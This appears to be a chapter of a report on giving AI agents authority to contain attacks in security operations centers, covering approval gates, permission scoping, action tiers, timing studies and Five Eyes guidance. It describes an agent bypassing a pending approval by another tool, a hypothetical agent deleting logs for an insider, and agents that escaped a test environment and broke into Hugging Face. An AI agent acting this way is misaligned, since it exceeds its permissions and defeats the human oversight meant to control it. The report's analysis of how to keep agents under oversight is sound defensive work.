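Until recently, language models in security operations centers mostly explained things to analysts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) surveys uses such as describing alerts in plain language, looking for anomalies in logs and drafting routine compliance reports. Commercial tools such as Microsoft Security Copilot suggested responses but left the decision to an analyst, according to *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026). These assistants needed no approval gate because they couldn't act, and an analyst had to carry out any response they suggested.

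By 2026, vendors were selling agents that investigate alerts and, in some cases, also contain attacks. *Advancing AI Powered SecOps*, from the consultancy BDO, describes a cautious approach in which agents assess how exposed a client is to a new flaw, estimate the blast radius and propose a response. Analysts keep control of response decisions.

Pondurance, which monitors security for other companies, gives its agent more authority. According to BriefGlance's *Pondurance Launches Autonomous AI-Powered SOC to Slash Threat Containment Time*, the agent can end a user's session in Microsoft's cloud service, cancel the tokens that keep an intruder logged in, and make the user set up two-step login again. Pondurance claims this cuts containment time by 90 percent.

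In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) released an agent that acts on "high-confidence threats" to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) gives two examples of such threats: stolen login tokens and "impossible travel," in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for a person to have traveled between them in the time available. Blackpoint claims that the agent contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. Neither figure measures how often the agent cuts off a legitimate user. In a product like this, whoever sets the cutoff for "high confidence" decides which cases a person reviews before the agent acts.

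People can judge some of these alerts almost as fast as an agent can. Participants in the earlier experiment on login alarms had the evidence in front of them and took about 20 seconds per alarm, although they were wrong about a quarter of the time. An agent probably saves most of the time by opening the alert at once and collecting the evidence. A company could keep that saving and still ask a person for the final decision, provided someone is at work.

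Microsoft's automatic attack disruption also acts without approval, but Microsoft chooses the evidence that triggers it, which makes it easier to limit than an agent that plans its own investigation.

### Approving actions instead of plans

Suppose a company requires approval before isolating a host. In a playbook, that requirement can cover the only step that takes a laptop offline. An agent with broad access might get the same result another way, for example by blocking the laptop's address at the firewall or running a script that turns off its network card. It might do this without trying to evade approval, since trying another tool is an ordinary way to finish a task when the isolation tool reports that it is waiting for approval.

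Approval has to apply to each action that changes something, or to the permission the agent needs to carry it out. Approving the agent's plan isn't enough, because the plan may change after the first search of the logs.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* uses a hypothetical case to show the risk of granting an agent broad permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published this guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the other "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand). In the case, a company gives an agent write access to its computers' files so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The company had approved an agent for patching, but the permissions it granted also let the agent delete evidence.

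LimaCharlie's tutorial has a similar weakness, since the key in its program can isolate a machine without an analyst's approval. A fixed program uses that key only where its author wrote the instruction, but an agent could use it at any point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and checking permission at every request instead of once at startup. For example, an analyst's approval could release a key that works once, on one laptop, for ten minutes.

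A gate on single actions can also miss harm that adds up. An agent with permission to isolate an ordinary laptop might isolate 300, one at a time. The company still needs a rate cap, which should also count the actions of any agents that the first one starts.

These limits have to be outside the agent's control, and the agent must not be able to get around them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment meant to contain them.

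### Limiting what an agent can request

One way to enforce the limits is to stop the language model from writing commands. In the system built by Koutidis and colleagues, the model can choose from only six kinds of action: block an address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script from a template. The model also names the target, such as an address or a process number, and ordinary software then builds the command.

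That software makes three checks before it sends anything. The action must be on the list, the target must have the right form, and the finished command must use only permitted programs and contain no characters that could add a second command. The system also limits how many actions it takes at a time.

In the earlier exercise with staged alerts, these checks would have caught only one of the model's five errors. In that case, the model proposed ending a program but took the target from the wrong field of the alert, so the target didn't have the right form. In the other four, the model proposed blocking an address instead of disabling an account. Those proposals would have passed every check because the action was permitted and the addresses were valid. Catching that kind of mistake requires a person or more evidence.

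The contents of the list also matter. It includes deleting a file, which staff can't undo without a copy, but leaves out host isolation. On the laptop running Mimikatz, the agent could end the program and disable the employee's account, but it couldn't disconnect the laptop from the network. The model was also small enough to run on a single Apple computer, so a stronger one might choose better.

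*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) sets limits for each agent separately. Every agent comes with a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. A second file tells the agent how to investigate, and a third describes the local network, including the services expected on it. A company can review these files before installing the agent, and can see in the manifest if a new version gives the agent more power.

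The agent finishes by submitting a report in a fixed format. The software acts only if the report contains the required fields, a confirmation of an attack and a request for an action listed in the manifest. Barbieri and colleagues also want the software to check that the target appeared in the data the agent saw, which would catch an invented address. In their experiment, they ran this check only afterwards, and every target passed.

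The team tested two agents on an emulated company network. One looked for an attacker's control server and the other for stolen data leaving the network. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Each agent could request only one action, a network block. The team attempted 36 trials with six language models, but requests to three of the models failed before any investigation began, which left 18 trials.

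In 13 of those trials, the agent blocked the attacker's server and the attack did not spread beyond the first machine. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. One failure was a mistaken judgment, in which the agent reported that it couldn't confirm an attack. The other four were formatting errors. Three times, the model wrote an analysis in prose and never submitted a report. Once, it wrote eight reports along the way but didn't include one in its final answer, so the software did nothing.

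One reason to ignore the earlier reports is that the agent may have revised its conclusions after writing them. But rejecting a report left the machine online, just as an unanswered request did in LimaCharlie's tutorial. The software should page a person whenever it rejects a report, because the alert that started the investigation is still unresolved.

Better models may make these failures rarer. GPT-5.2 blocked the attack in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did so in two of six. In one trial, the attacker's server shared an address with a harmless monitoring service, and the agent spared the service by blocking only the port the attacker was using. But every trial contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block something harmless.

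### Choosing which requests reach a person

A permitted action may still need approval in some cases. Roy and Singh's system decides which cases by estimating the damage an action would do. A language model suggests what an attacker might be doing, and other software discards suggestions that the layout of the network rules out. The system then ranks the possible responses:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

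Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and a company can change the weights. Responses with a high business impact go to an analyst, and the software may carry out the rest.

Roy and Singh worked through one case, in which someone uses a finance employee's stolen login to reach a database server that the employee has never used. Isolating the employee's workstation scored 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and watching 0.105. The system recommended isolation, but only as a dry run on an invented network of 50 machines.

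The score leaves out p, the probability that the alarm is real. Isolation scored 0.599 when the language model was 74 percent confident that this was an attack, and it would have scored the same at 20 percent. The weights also favor drastic action. If isolating the order server had the same containment value and a business impact of 0.9, it would score 0.374, still far above watching. Only the separate limit on business impact would send that case to a person, so the limit matters much more than the weights.

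The system also ruled out a harmless explanation because it had no record of a task that would explain the employee's access to that server. In many companies, the records are too poor to support that conclusion. The employee might, for example, have been covering for a colleague.

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, sort actions into tiers in advance instead of scoring each case:

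- The software may collect evidence at any time, for example by searching EDR records.
- It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second language model has checked the reasoning.
- A person must approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network.

The paper is inconsistent about mailboxes and other reversible cases, because elsewhere it requires a person to approve any change to the company's systems. It also counts disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although an analyst can usually release an isolated laptop with one command. Microsoft isolates employees' workstations automatically, so it would take the same laptop offline immediately, without the approval the paper requires.

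The language model in this design explains the verdict to the analyst but doesn't choose the response. Separate software, trained by trial and error on past logins, decides what evidence to collect and when to give a verdict, which requires evidence from at least two sources. In tests on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91 percent of the attacks that the software reported were real, and it found 87 percent of the real attacks. The researchers don't report how many bad proposals the second language model stopped.

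If the 91 percent precision held on a company's own network, it would exceed even the 75 percent threshold for isolating the order server at once. But precision falls when attacks are rarer, so the company would have to measure it again there before relying on it.

### Six seconds, and then a person

The abstract of *SENTINEL-RL* reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle ending in human approval. But the detailed timings, taken over 100 runs, stop when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so the 6.3 seconds include no time for the analyst to read the recommendation or decide.

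Writing the explanation took about 3.8 of those seconds. Where the software is allowed to act alone, it could act first and write the explanation afterwards. Another 2.3 seconds passed before the alert, which fires when one machine makes about 25 logins within ten seconds. Logins arrived at ten a second in the test, so most of that time was spent waiting for enough of them. An intruder who logged in to a new machine once a minute would not set off the alert.

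The table compares these timings with others. The measurements start and stop at different points, so the fastest system isn't necessarily the best.

| Who or what | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and Singh | Alert arrives | Software ranks the responses | 0.5 seconds |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | First login in a suspicious burst | Recommendation appears on screen | 6.3 seconds (median) |
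| Koutidis and colleagues | Alert | Proposed action | 19 to 58 seconds |
| Barbieri and colleagues | First request to the model | Network block | 26 to 76 seconds |
| Microsoft's software at QNET | First alert | Machine offline | 128 seconds |
| A person judging a prepared login alarm | Alarm appears | Decision | 16 to 21 seconds |
| An analyst investigating a high-severity alert | Investigation begins | Investigation ends | 10 to 20 minutes |

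With a system as fast as SENTINEL-RL, any human approval step is the slowest step. If an analyst took 20 seconds to approve, that would be about three-quarters of the total time. If the analyst investigated for ten minutes first, it would be 99 percent.

The approval gate can still be fast enough, because even a ten-minute investigation can fit within the average breakout time if the analyst starts at once. When the software already takes only six seconds, making it faster saves almost no time. The company would save more by having the agent prepare the evidence, so that the analyst can decide in one minute instead of ten.

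### What security staff would hand over

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defenses by attacking them. Each listed possible uses of language models and rated their impact and feasibility, then drew an ideal workflow and argued against it.

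They were happiest to delegate writing, and rated incident reports and summaries of new threats high on both impact and feasibility. Many also valued help with unfamiliar devices and with turning questions into log searches. They considered sorting alerts feasible too, but most wanted a model to assist an analyst rather than replace one. A majority rejected using models for core decisions such as detecting and analyzing attacks.

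Missing context was a common complaint. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. The file in *PocketAgents* that describes the local network should help, if someone keeps it up to date.

The participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk in almost every interview. The same manager explained that staff might see that the model is usually right, skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. This could happen even with an approval gate in the workflow, because analysts could approve actions without reviewing them.

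A majority wanted models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people, because they feared missing an attack. That is reasonable for an assistant that only raises alerts, but in an agent with permission to isolate machines, the same bias would cause more outages. If the agent needed approval first, analysts would get more requests and have less time for each, which encourages the over-reliance they were worried about.

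Two analysts disagreed about automated response. One considered automated actions too risky. The other thought delay was the greater danger, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both had more than ten years' experience. The first worked for a managed SOC, where a mistake interrupts a customer's business, and the second defended their own organization. Two people are too few to show whether this difference in their jobs explains the disagreement.

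The second analyst's argument is strong for an ordinary employee. Eight hours without access costs $480 at the earlier rate of $60 an hour. If waiting for approval would let a real attack do $6,000 of damage, locking the account at once is cheaper on average when the alarm has more than about a 7 percent chance of being real. The argument is weaker for an administrator who may be needed to stop the attack, and it doesn't apply to the order server.

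Security chiefs in the study thought the volume of alerts made some automation unavoidable. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language model for parts of incident response, including impossible-travel alerts. Another asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor.

The study recorded opinions and did not test what the models could do. Its participants already used language models, and the models improved considerably over the 16 months of interviews. One engineer was only testing automatic report writing when first interviewed, and later told the researchers that the SOC was using it in production.

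### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 covers all kinds of agents, not only those that defend networks. It tells organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also says that a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences. Its examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records. Under the guidance, any request to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval.

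The guidance leaves each organization to classify its own actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, but a person must also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents is weak evidence for taking an action if they all read the same logs.

The agencies also insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The manifests in *PocketAgents* easily meet this requirement, because a person writes them and the agent can't change them. It is less clear whether Roy and Singh's system does. People set the limit on business impact, but software estimates the impact of each action. If an estimate wrongly falls below the limit, the action never reaches an analyst. An agent that estimated the impact of its own actions would be partly deciding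 when it needed approval.

The guidance is best read as allowing an agent to investigate and propose a high-impact action but not carry it out alone. A strict reading would be contradictory, because an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never have a high-impact action for anyone to approve. The guidance also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures.

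On July 24, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a somewhat more encouraging statement. It says agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders and advises organizations to start with lower-risk uses and expand from there. It still calls for human approval of high-impact actions and for ways to interrupt an agent and reverse what it has done.

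### When an action is both urgent and high-impact

Isolating the order server is a high-impact action, so under this guidance a person should approve it. On a Friday night with nobody on call, the request would wait until Monday. But in the earlier example, isolating the server immediately was cheaper if the alarm was more than about 4 percent likely to be real.

Under the guidance, an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. This is a safe default for an agent that handles invoices, because an unpaid invoice can usually wait, but a security agent that stops to ask leaves a possibly compromised server online.

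Supporters of autonomous defense say people can't keep up with attackers who use AI. Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, told Fairfield that the industry is heading toward "agents fighting agents". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, also wants defenders to find and fix threats at machine speed. MSP Today's *The Next SOC Shift Is Here* is favorable to Blackpoint's agent but says people should still be involved where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

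Singh sells such an agent, but the argument about speed is sound, since an agent can investigate an alert at three in the morning when nobody else would. The comparison with attackers fails, however, because mistakes do more harm to defenders. If an agent crashes the wrong server, an attacker loses little, while a defender loses a day of orders. Of the four research designs, only SENTINEL-RL has a measured rate of false accusations, and its tests stopped at a recommendation, without isolating anything.

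Part of the conflict depends on what counts as approval. The guidance calls for "prior human approval", which could include permission given in advance. For example, the manager of the order system might allow the agent to isolate the server at night if two independent signals indicate an attack. A person would then have made the decision, although not about that particular alarm. But if any standing permission counted, the rule would restrict very little. The permission should at least specify the machine, the hours and the evidence required, and it should expire unless the manager renews it.

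The agent could also take a smaller step while it waits for approval. In the earlier example, an alarm on the order server is 50 percent likely to be real, isolating the server at once costs $45,000 on average, and waiting 20 minutes costs $15,000. If the agent could block the server from opening new connections to other machines during the wait, at a cost of $1,000 in lost orders, and this prevented 80 percent of the damage in that time, the average cost would fall to $4,000. A person would still decide whether to isolate the server.

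This works best when an analyst will answer soon. Over a weekend, an intruder could find a way around the block or steal the data already on the server. The company would still need someone on call or advance permission for full isolation.
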